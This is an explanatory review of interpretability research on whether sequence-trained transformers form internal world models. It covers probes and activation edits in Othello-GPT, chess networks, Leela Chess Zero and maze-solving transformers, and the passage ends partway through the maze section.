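# Do language models build world models of rule-governed domains, and does this extend to open-ended understanding?

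## What is a world model, and how does one look for it inside a network?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of a domain, such as a board game or the streets of a city, that a system can use to work out the domain's current state or predict what will happen next. Engineers sometimes build one into a robot or a game-playing program. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to continue text and have no component designed to be a world model. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns only to continue sequences also learns to represent the things those sequences are about.

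A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and can be single moves in the transcript of a game. In next-token prediction, the network takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Companies train their chatbots further after this stage, but most of the small networks that researchers build to study world models get only next-token training.

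Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there instead of replacing it. For the numbers x at one position, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the passage through one layer in two steps:

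x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation, usually written h. In Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, h is a list of 512 numbers. After the last layer, the network converts h into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can read it at any depth, or add something to it and let the later layers process the result.

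Accurate prediction does not show what a network has learned. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but it had picked up on rulers, which appeared more often in that collection's pictures of malignant lesions. Sceptics suspect that language models rely on similar shortcuts on a vast scale. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes "bags of heuristics", large numbers of disconnected rules of thumb that work in particular cases and may contradict one another. Mitchell also quotes the opposing view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text well also learns about the world. She cites a 2022 survey in which language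 researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

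### Three senses of the term

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed an early version of this idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, so it can try out alternatives before it acts. For example, a person who designs a bridge in thought can judge whether it will bear a train without building it first. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the way the tide does.

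Much of what researchers now call a world model falls well short of that idea. Mitchell describes a useful scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, that uses the solar system as its example. The lowest level is a lookup table, a fixed list of stored answers. Next is a map of the planets, which shows which one is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model whose parts move as the planets do, can show that. But predicting how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier takes a simulator that includes the forces.

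The map, the orrery and the simulator correspond to three senses of "world model":

- a representation from which one can recover the state of the domain, meaning the facts about it that fix what can happen next;
- a model of how states change;
- a model that supports what-if questions, including questions about conditions that never occur in the data.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and reward, "world model" generally means a model of how an environment changes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the standard form: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution, and a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next state. Such a model can be used to answer one kind of what-if question, which is what would follow from a different action. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists prediction, simulation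 and decision-making as uses of world models.

Research on the internals of language models has mostly used a weaker definition of a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of transformers that learn several Othello-like games at once, defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data, and distinguishes this from the reinforcement-learning sense. Li and colleagues likewise leave actions and their results to future work. Because definitions differ, a paper and its critic can both be right when they disagree about whether a network has a world model.

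### States and histories

Whichever sense of "world model" we mean, we have to specify what the states are, and *From Tokens to States* shows why. It fits every language model into the reinforcement-learning scheme by defining the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the transition as appending that token. This is formally correct, but it gives every language model a world model by definition, and the transition rule contains nothing about chess, France, or anything else the text describes.

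Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid this by asking about one particular world model that the researcher specifies in advance. It consists of a state space Φ, the set of possible states of the domain, and a map φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each input sequence x. In noughts and crosses, for example, x is a list of moves and Φ contains the possible arrangements of marks. The sequences "centre, top left, bottom right" and "bottom right, top left, centre" both put crosses in the centre and at bottom right and a nought at top left, so φ maps them to the same state. The order in which the crosses were placed doesn't affect what can happen next, so the state doesn't include it.

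Under Li and colleagues' definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers the state from its activations, so that g(h) = φ(x), at least to a good approximation. The function must be simple because an unrestricted g could replay the game from the list of moves, and any activation that preserved the moves would pass. The definition also does not depend on how well the network performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

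### Reading an activation and changing it

The usual choice for g is a linear probe:

predicted fact = W·h + b

Here W is a grid of weights and b a constant offset. The experimenter runs the trained network on many sequences with known states, records h at some layer, and fits W and b so that the predictions match the known states as closely as possible, leaving the network unchanged. The experimenter then judges the probe by its performance on sequences not used in the fitting. Nanda and colleagues held back 1,000 games for this. They also trained the same kind of probe on a transformer with random weights, to see how much a probe can extract from a network that has learned nothing.

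If the fact is a category, such as whether a square is empty, the probe computes a score for each category, the highest score wins, and the result is a percentage of correct answers. If the fact is a quantity, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose four places lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the probe gives 12, 18, 33 and 39. The squared errors add up to 18. The squared distances from the average, 25, add up to 500. R² is therefore 1 − 18/500, or 0.964. A probe that answered 25 every time would score 0, and on new examples a bad probe can score below that.

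A good score may still be uninteresting, so Li and colleagues set two conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the state from the raw input, since otherwise the network may merely have passed along what it received. Even a simple input can contain the state, because by a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough window of measurements of a single number can contain a faithful image of a whole system with many moving parts. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if the output does not contain the state in an equally simple form, since a network trained to label the mood of a text, for example, will represent mood because its task requires it.

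A probe establishes a correlation. Experimenters then intervene by changing the activation to see whether the network's output depends on what the probe reads. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 study of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

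With a linear probe the same thing takes a single addition. Each row of W is a direction w in the space of activations, for example the direction for "this square holds an opponent's piece". Chawla and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues before them, replace

h by h + γw

where γ sets the strength of the push. The probe's own reading goes up automatically, by γ times the squared length of w, so that change proves nothing. What matters is the response of the later layers, which nobody fitted to the probe. In a board game one can score it exactly: work out which moves would be legal on the altered board, compare them with the moves the network now ranks highest, and count the errors in both directions. The count with no intervention serves as the baseline.

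### Four tests

The minimum requirement is that a probe can recover the state φ(x) from h on new sequences. This shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it, or even that training put it there. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe recovered two underlying coordinates with an R² close to 1 from an untrained network with about 100 hidden units.

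Showing that the network uses the state is harder. It requires an intervention that changes the represented state and shifts the output to what would be correct in the altered state. If this succeeds, the representation helps produce the output, though perhaps only in a small way. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" only if it fully determines the output. The neuron in the review network was not causally complete, since it influenced the tone of a text without determining its next character. A network can pass the intervention test and still rely on local shortcuts for much of its work.

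The next requirement is that the state be consistent across histories. If φ(x) = φ(x′), the network should allow the same continuations after x as after x′, and if two states allow different continuations, its predictions should differ too. An experimenter can check this from the outputs alone. The check can expose faults that ordinary accuracy hides, because a network may propose a legal next move almost every time and still treat two move sequences that reach the same position as if they reached different ones. But passing does not show how the network achieves this consistency, since a lookup table with one row for every state would also pass, even though it could do nothing beyond the task it was made for.

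The last test is therefore whether the state carries over to new tasks. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the point through Kepler and Newton. Both could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's ideas also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues turn this into a procedure. In its simplest form, they give every state in Φ an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, adapt the network to a small set of labelled sequences, and look at the labels it then gives to other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings and measure how often two sequences in the same state get the same label, and how often two sequences in different states get different ones. Both measures are necessary, because a network that labelled every sequence 0 would score perfectly on the first.

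The reasoning is that a network organised around the states should generalise according to them when it has little other information. But arbitrary labels test only whether the network groups histories by state, not whether it can work out what would happen under changed rules. Passing would therefore not show that the network has a model like the simulator in Andreas's scale or Craik's bridge.

Success on any of the four is also relative to the Φ the researcher chose, and may hold only for some inputs. Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is "local" world models, which operate in some contexts but not others. The rules of a board game supply Φ and φ, but nobody has a list of the states for a conversation or a news story.

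## What did the Othello experiments find?

Othello is a two-player board game played on an 8-by-8 grid with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square, and the move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then turn over. A player who has no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

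Suppose White starts on D4 and E5 and Black on D5 and E4, with rows numbered from the top. Black opens with D3. The white disc on D4 is then between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White's next disc must trap black discs between itself and E5, the only white disc left. The only legal moves are C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal, C5, which traps D5 along the row, and E3, which traps E4 in the column.

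It is easy to tell from a list of Othello moves which squares are occupied, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Working out a disc's colour is harder, because a disc can turn over many times in a game and a move can turn discs several squares away. In general, one has to replay the game to know a square's current colour.

### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on such lists. The model has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all.

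The training data were 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides chose randomly among their legal moves. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none. After Black opens with D3, for example, C3, C5 and E3 each get a probability of one third. Knowing good strategy doesn't improve these predictions, so the only useful thing for the network to learn is which moves are legal.

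It learned this almost perfectly. On games it had not seen, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. A second network, which learned from about 140,000 games between human players, did worse, with an error rate of 5.17%. (It also did badly on tests of consistency by Vafa and colleagues, sometimes accepting a move after one opening and rejecting it after another that led to the same board.)

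The first network probably didn't just store its training games. Those 20 million games, at about 60 moves each, contain some 1.2 billion moves, or about 47 for every weight in the network. Othello also has far more possible games than a network of this size could store.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the network had simply memorized sequences of moves. They removed every game that began with one of Black's four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02% on sequences it could not have stored. Some of those sequences may have led to boards it had encountered in training, but the network receives only moves, so it could benefit from a familiar board only by treating different sequences alike. The experiment rules out stored sequences as the explanation, but leaves open whether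 the network computes a board or applies many local rules to the moves.

### Finding and editing the board

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. The researchers then tried a slightly more powerful probe with one hidden layer:

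scores = W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · h)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot capture. This probe got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. Its error stayed above 25% on the random network, so the probe's extra power alone does not explain the improvement. The probe was less accurate on the network trained on human games, with an error of 9.4% at best.

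The next step was to change the board and watch the predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation x, in small steps, until the probe reported a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single disc:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, at the position of the latest move, because later layers take in information from earlier moves and would otherwise partly restore the original board.

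The opening position above shows what a successful edit should do. After Black's D3, the disc on D4 is black. Suppose an experimenter changes the network's record of D4 back to white and leaves everything else alone. Asterisks mark White's legal moves:

```
   After Black's D3         D4 edited to white

     C  D  E  F               C  D  E  F
  2  .  .  .  .            2  .  *  .  .
  3  *  B  *  .            3  .  B  *  .
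  4  .  B  B  .            4  .  W  B  *
  5  *  B  W  .            5  *  B  W  .
  6  .  .  .  .            6  .  *  .  .
```

C3 is now illegal because the disc it would have trapped, on D4, is white. That disc also makes three new moves legal: D2 traps D3, D6 traps D5, and F4 traps E4. C5 and E3 are still legal because they trap D5 and E4, respectively, against E5. If the network's predictions depend on its record of the board, it should stop predicting C3 and start predicting D2, D6 and F4, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

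No real game reaches the edited board, which has three black discs and two white. When there are five discs on the board, only Black has moved, and Black's first move always flips one white disc, leaving four black and one white. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow certain openings would have no training examples of this position to rely on.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it can't. In each test, they took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without any edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same altered boards. Each wrong move counts as two errors because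 it also displaces a right one, so an average of 0.12 amounts to about six wrong moves in a hundred tests.

The unreachable boards are more informative than the reachable ones. In the first version of the paper, Li, Hopkins and colleagues explain that a probe might translate some record of the move sequence into a board that exists only in the probe. No legal move sequence produces an unreachable board, so correct predictions for these boards suggest that the network can represent the board itself.

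The researchers used the same technique to find which squares matter to a prediction, editing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on human games, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

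### Mine and yours

These results suggested that the network represented the board and that this representation affected its output, yet linear probes could hardly recover it. Nanda and colleagues studied the same trained network and found the reason. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the first probes had been trained to label discs black or white. Linear probes trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with about 75% with the old labels.

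The two codings contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. For a linear probe they are very different:

| Network's record of the square | Colour if Black is to move | Colour if White is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's turn is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no choice of weights gets all four cases right. For example, a probe that treats "mine" as evidence for black is right when Black is to move and wrong when White is.

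This also explains the 75% score. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 74%. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts, so the first team's nonlinear probe probably did the last step of the calculation itself.

Coding the discs as "mine" and "yours", as the network does, is also simpler than coding them by colour. Othello's rules are the same for both players with the colours exchanged, so a network that uses this coding can apply one procedure to every move.

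With a linear probe, an experimenter can edit the network's record of the board by adding one vector at each layer. In the worked example it is White's turn, so the network should record the black disc on D4 as "yours", and the experimenter adds the direction for "mine" to change it to white. Over 1,000 tests in which Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour, the average number of errors was 0.10 with this edit, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the more elaborate method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty". Such a simple change would be unlikely to produce the right set of new moves if the probe's directions were unrelated to how the later layers work.

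The experiments also show part of how the model computes the board state. Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves. The first layer's attention heads also pass on which squares have already been played. A probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% after it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the move had not flipped that disc, averaging 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. A person replaying a game would use this information to update the board after each move. But the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay a 60-move game this way, and how it gets from the flips to the full board remained unclear.

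The board doesn't fully explain the network's play either. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move, this order often reverses, more so towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late positions allow simpler methods, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board continued to work in 1,000 late positions, so the network still uses the board at this stage, but apparently alongside something else.

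### Structure among the directions

A full set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Treated as a list, they do not show that "D4 is mine" has anything in common with "D5 is mine" or "D4 is empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for those relations. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and scores a combination as

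score(square, label) = rᵀ · B · f

where B is a grid of numbers that the probe computes from the activation by a linear map. The vectors for squares and labels are the same in every game, and B holds the current position.

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, and edits made with it left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. The square vectors trace out the board's rows and columns. The label vectors separate empty squares from occupied ones along one axis and the two players' discs along another.

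The probe needs 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear one, but much of the reduction has little to do with the structure of Othello. A probe that chooses among three labels needs only two independent directions per square, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change which score is highest. Removing that redundancy alone brings the linear probe down to 65,536 parameters. The first probe is still about 14% smaller, so the squares share some structure, but not much by this measure.

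### Other networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different sizes and also found that the mine-and-yours coding makes the board linearly readable. Even their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, ranked a legal move first about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board with about 91% accuracy from the first layer of deeper networks, and did about as well on one-layer networks.

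To test whether the networks used this board, the researchers took two possible moves from the same position. They gave the network the second move, then altered its activation so that the probe read the board that the first move would have produced. If the rest of the network relied on the board, its scores for the next move should then have resembled those after the first move. This did not happen in the one-layer networks. A four-layer network with a single attention head responded much as the full-sized one did.

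In the one-layer network, a probe can read the board, but the network clearly does not use it. This is partly expected, because the only step after the edited layer is the conversion into move scores. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no noticeable effect in the last two, where the probe was most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues think the network finishes computing the board about halfway through and then turns it into moves, so later edits come too late to affect the moves even though a probe can still read the board.

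*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The rate was between 7.6% and 16.6% with 2 million games, and between 33.8% and 77.2% with 2,000, so the models needed more than 2 million games to avoid illegal moves almost entirely. Previous training on ordinary text didn't generally help, and often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even after training on the full set.

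Yuan and Søgaard present their results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work, largely because of what they call "unsupervised grounding". They use this phrase for matching the activations of different models to one another, not to the squares of a real board. They looked for a linear map that would carry the final-layer activations of one model onto those of another. In the unsupervised version, they did this without using information about which activations came from the same position. They trained a second network to identify which model an activation came from, adjusted the map until that network could no longer do so, and then refined the match with a further procedure. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched activations, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

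The abstract reports scores of up to 99%, while the paper's table of unsupervised results runs from 72.6% to 97.2%. Even the highest score would show only that two models represent games in similar ways, and models that shared the same faulty shortcuts could score just as well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they still made illegal moves between about 24% and 38% of the time. The similarity is interesting, particularly between such different architectures, but it is weaker evidence that a model represents the board than the edits are, because the edits check a network's predictions against the rules.

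### Several games in one network

A network trained only on Othello can devote all its capacity to that game, so Chawla and colleagues tested what happens when one network has to learn two games with conflicting rules. They invented variants of Othello and trained networks on 40 million games, half from each of two rule sets, without labelling the games by rule set. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line turn over. If Black traps white discs on B1, C1 and D1, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but C1 stays white in NoMidFlip. In another, DelFlank, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs are removed. A third game, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

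The networks trained on two games learned each almost as well as networks trained on that game alone, and they represented both boards in largely the same way. In the network that learned Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but a probe trained on Othello could still edit the network's representation of a DelFlank board nearly as well as a probe trained on DelFlank.

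The probe directions for Iago and Othello at first seemed unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98. The same treatment of random directions gave 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then fitted one rotation to the activations and applied it partway through the network while it processed an Othello game. At every layer but the last, this made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The network's internal layout of the board therefore depends very little on which token stands for which square.

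Using the same code for two games creates a difficulty when a list of moves is legal in both but leads to different boards. This happens often with Othello and NoMidFlip, and the best prediction then weights each game's legal moves by the probability that the list came from that game. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network does this. The fourth layer's MLP produces a signal only on the squares where the two games differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. On ambiguous lists, moves legal only in Othello initially received 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in just one of the games. The researchers could raise that share to 68% or reduce it to 1% by pushing this small circuit in one direction or the other.

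The network behaved differently with DelFlank. Othello and DelFlank diverge so quickly that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still look like possible Othello games after ten moves. On such move sequences, a probe read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had dropped the DelFlank board, which almost never mattered in training, although pushing its early layers towards DelFlank raised the accuracy to 77.4%. The network's representations therefore depend on what was useful in training as well as on the rules that generated the games. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games, in equal proportions and with one size of network, so it is unclear how a network would handle hundreds of overlapping rule systems.

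### Reading broken rules

While these experiments all tested whether the network represents the board, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules that govern how one board may follow another. They had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout, which means about 0.2% of moves were illegal. This is higher than the 0.01% in the original test because sampling sometimes selects an unlikely move, while the original test checked only the network's first choice.

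Cao and colleagues then took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal move of one of three kinds: a move onto an occupied square, a move onto an empty square that traps nothing, or a move that would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe on the network's activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe sorted moves into four classes (legal and the three violations) with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves onto occupied squares. The network's training games contained no illegal moves, so it had no examples from which to learn a category for them.

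A second method needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next,

d = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

and compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. After an illegal move, the steps tend to become shorter relative to those before it. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, a score based on this change ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, and about 75% of the time after a further method has broken the activations down into simpler features. That is better than chance but too unreliable to identify individual violations.

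These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave the causal test to future work. Nobody has yet shown that shifting the activations towards "illegal" changes Othello-GPT's next prediction the way shifting D4 from "yours" to "mine" should.

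## Has the same been found in chess, mazes, programs and other formal tasks?

Probes read Othello-GPT's board less accurately when the network was trained on human games, which are much scarcer, than when it was trained on random ones. A clear internal board might therefore depend on artificial data in which every legal move is equally likely. Chess is a good test of this because billions of human games are online.

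### Chess from lists of moves

The hidden state in chess is mostly the contents of the 64 squares. Each square is empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, which makes 13 possibilities, compared with three in Othello.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on human games and tested, without a probe, how well it tracked the board. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to, so they could give the model the first token and check which square it predicted next. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, the token f1 selects White's bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it has apparently got the kind of piece wrong, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has missed the pawn there.

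After training on 200,000 games, the network's first choice was legal 97.7% of the time in positions 51 to 100 moves into games it had not seen. With 15,000 training games, the figure was 74.0%. The better-trained network's figure fell to 91.9% when the experimenters selected a movable piece other than the one the player had moved. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which people make moves for a reason, whereas a piece picked arbitrarily may have legal moves but no sensible ones.

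In some training runs they also inserted the letter for a piece, such as N for knight, before a random selection of moves. After training, they could use the letter to ask the network where such a piece stood. The network trained on 200,000 games gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time. For the network trained on only 15,000 games, training with the letters also raised the share of predicted destinations that were legal from 74.0% to 88.4%.

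Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined the internals of chess networks trained on 16 million human games, written in ordinary chess notation with each character as a token. The larger of his two networks has 16 layers and 50 million weights. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1,300. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating stored games.

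Karvonen's linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of chess squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Following the Othello result, he used the probes to classify pieces as "my" or "your" pieces instead of white or black. He then found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, and sampled new moves. Of these moves, 92.0% were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations unchanged.

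That comparison overstates the edit's success. Without the edit, the network usually picks a move for the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged this would also improve the result. But the share of moves that were legal on the *original* board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because the network began to move other pieces onto the vacated square. At least 6.6% of its moves must have been legal only with the piece gone. This is harder to explain unless the network treated the square as empty. The edit also weakened the network's representation of other pawns.

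Predicting moves in human games depends partly on facts that are not on the board, such as the players' skill, because weak and strong players choose different moves. The network was never given any ratings, but a linear probe could tell players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

To edit the network's representation of skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and added the difference (strong minus weak) to the activations during play. In ordinary games this raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference reduced it to 11.9%. Adding it had a much larger effect in games that started with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by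 weak players, so the network had apparently been predicting bad moves to match a bad opening. A researcher who based the state Φ only on the rules of chess would have missed the skill variable, because the rules are the same for strong and weak players.

### Looking ahead in a chess engine

A record of the current board is a world model only in the weakest of the three senses. Choosing a good move can require a model of how the board would change. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a model in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine.

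Leela's network is a transformer but not a language model. It learned to match the choices of a search program, not to continue a transcript. It receives the complete board, with one position in the network for each square, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from past moves. In normal play, Leela combines this network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

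They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network anticipates the rook's move, its activation at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight's move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, chosen to affect the network's choice strongly and the weaker network's choice only slightly. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activation at a single square from the changed board into the run on the original, a technique called activation patching. At the tenth layer, copying the square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle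 averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Zeroing the number that controls this link had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 links together. A simple probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

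Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead would be useful. They followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, but this varies widely between positions.

Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The signs of look-ahead were much the same as in puzzles the network solved. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann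 and colleagues pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

### Mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers mazes written as text. Each text lists the pairs of neighbouring cells that connect, in random order, followed by a start, a target and the shortest path between them. The text therefore describes the layout directly, whereas a network trained on Othello moves has to infer the board from them. The maze network still has to assemble the layout from the scattered pairs and find the path.

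Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from the activation at a single token, the marker that opens the path. During training, the walls became easier to read at about the same time as the network improved on new mazes. Yet the larger network, with 9.6 million weights, reached the target in 99.2% of branching test mazes, while only 84.0% of its paths were valid. In at least 15% of these mazes, it arrived by an illegal route, for example through a wall. They left interventions to future work.

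Early attempts to edit maze networks with directions from linear probes had little success. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tried sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of "features" and how to rebuild each activation from a few of them. The researcher doesn't decide in advance what the features stand for.

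Spies and colleagues applied this to two six-layer transformers that solved about 95% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. One transformer then represents each connection with a single feature, while the other uses a general semicolon feature and a feature specific to the connection. This two-feature representation may explain why edits along a single probe direction had failed.

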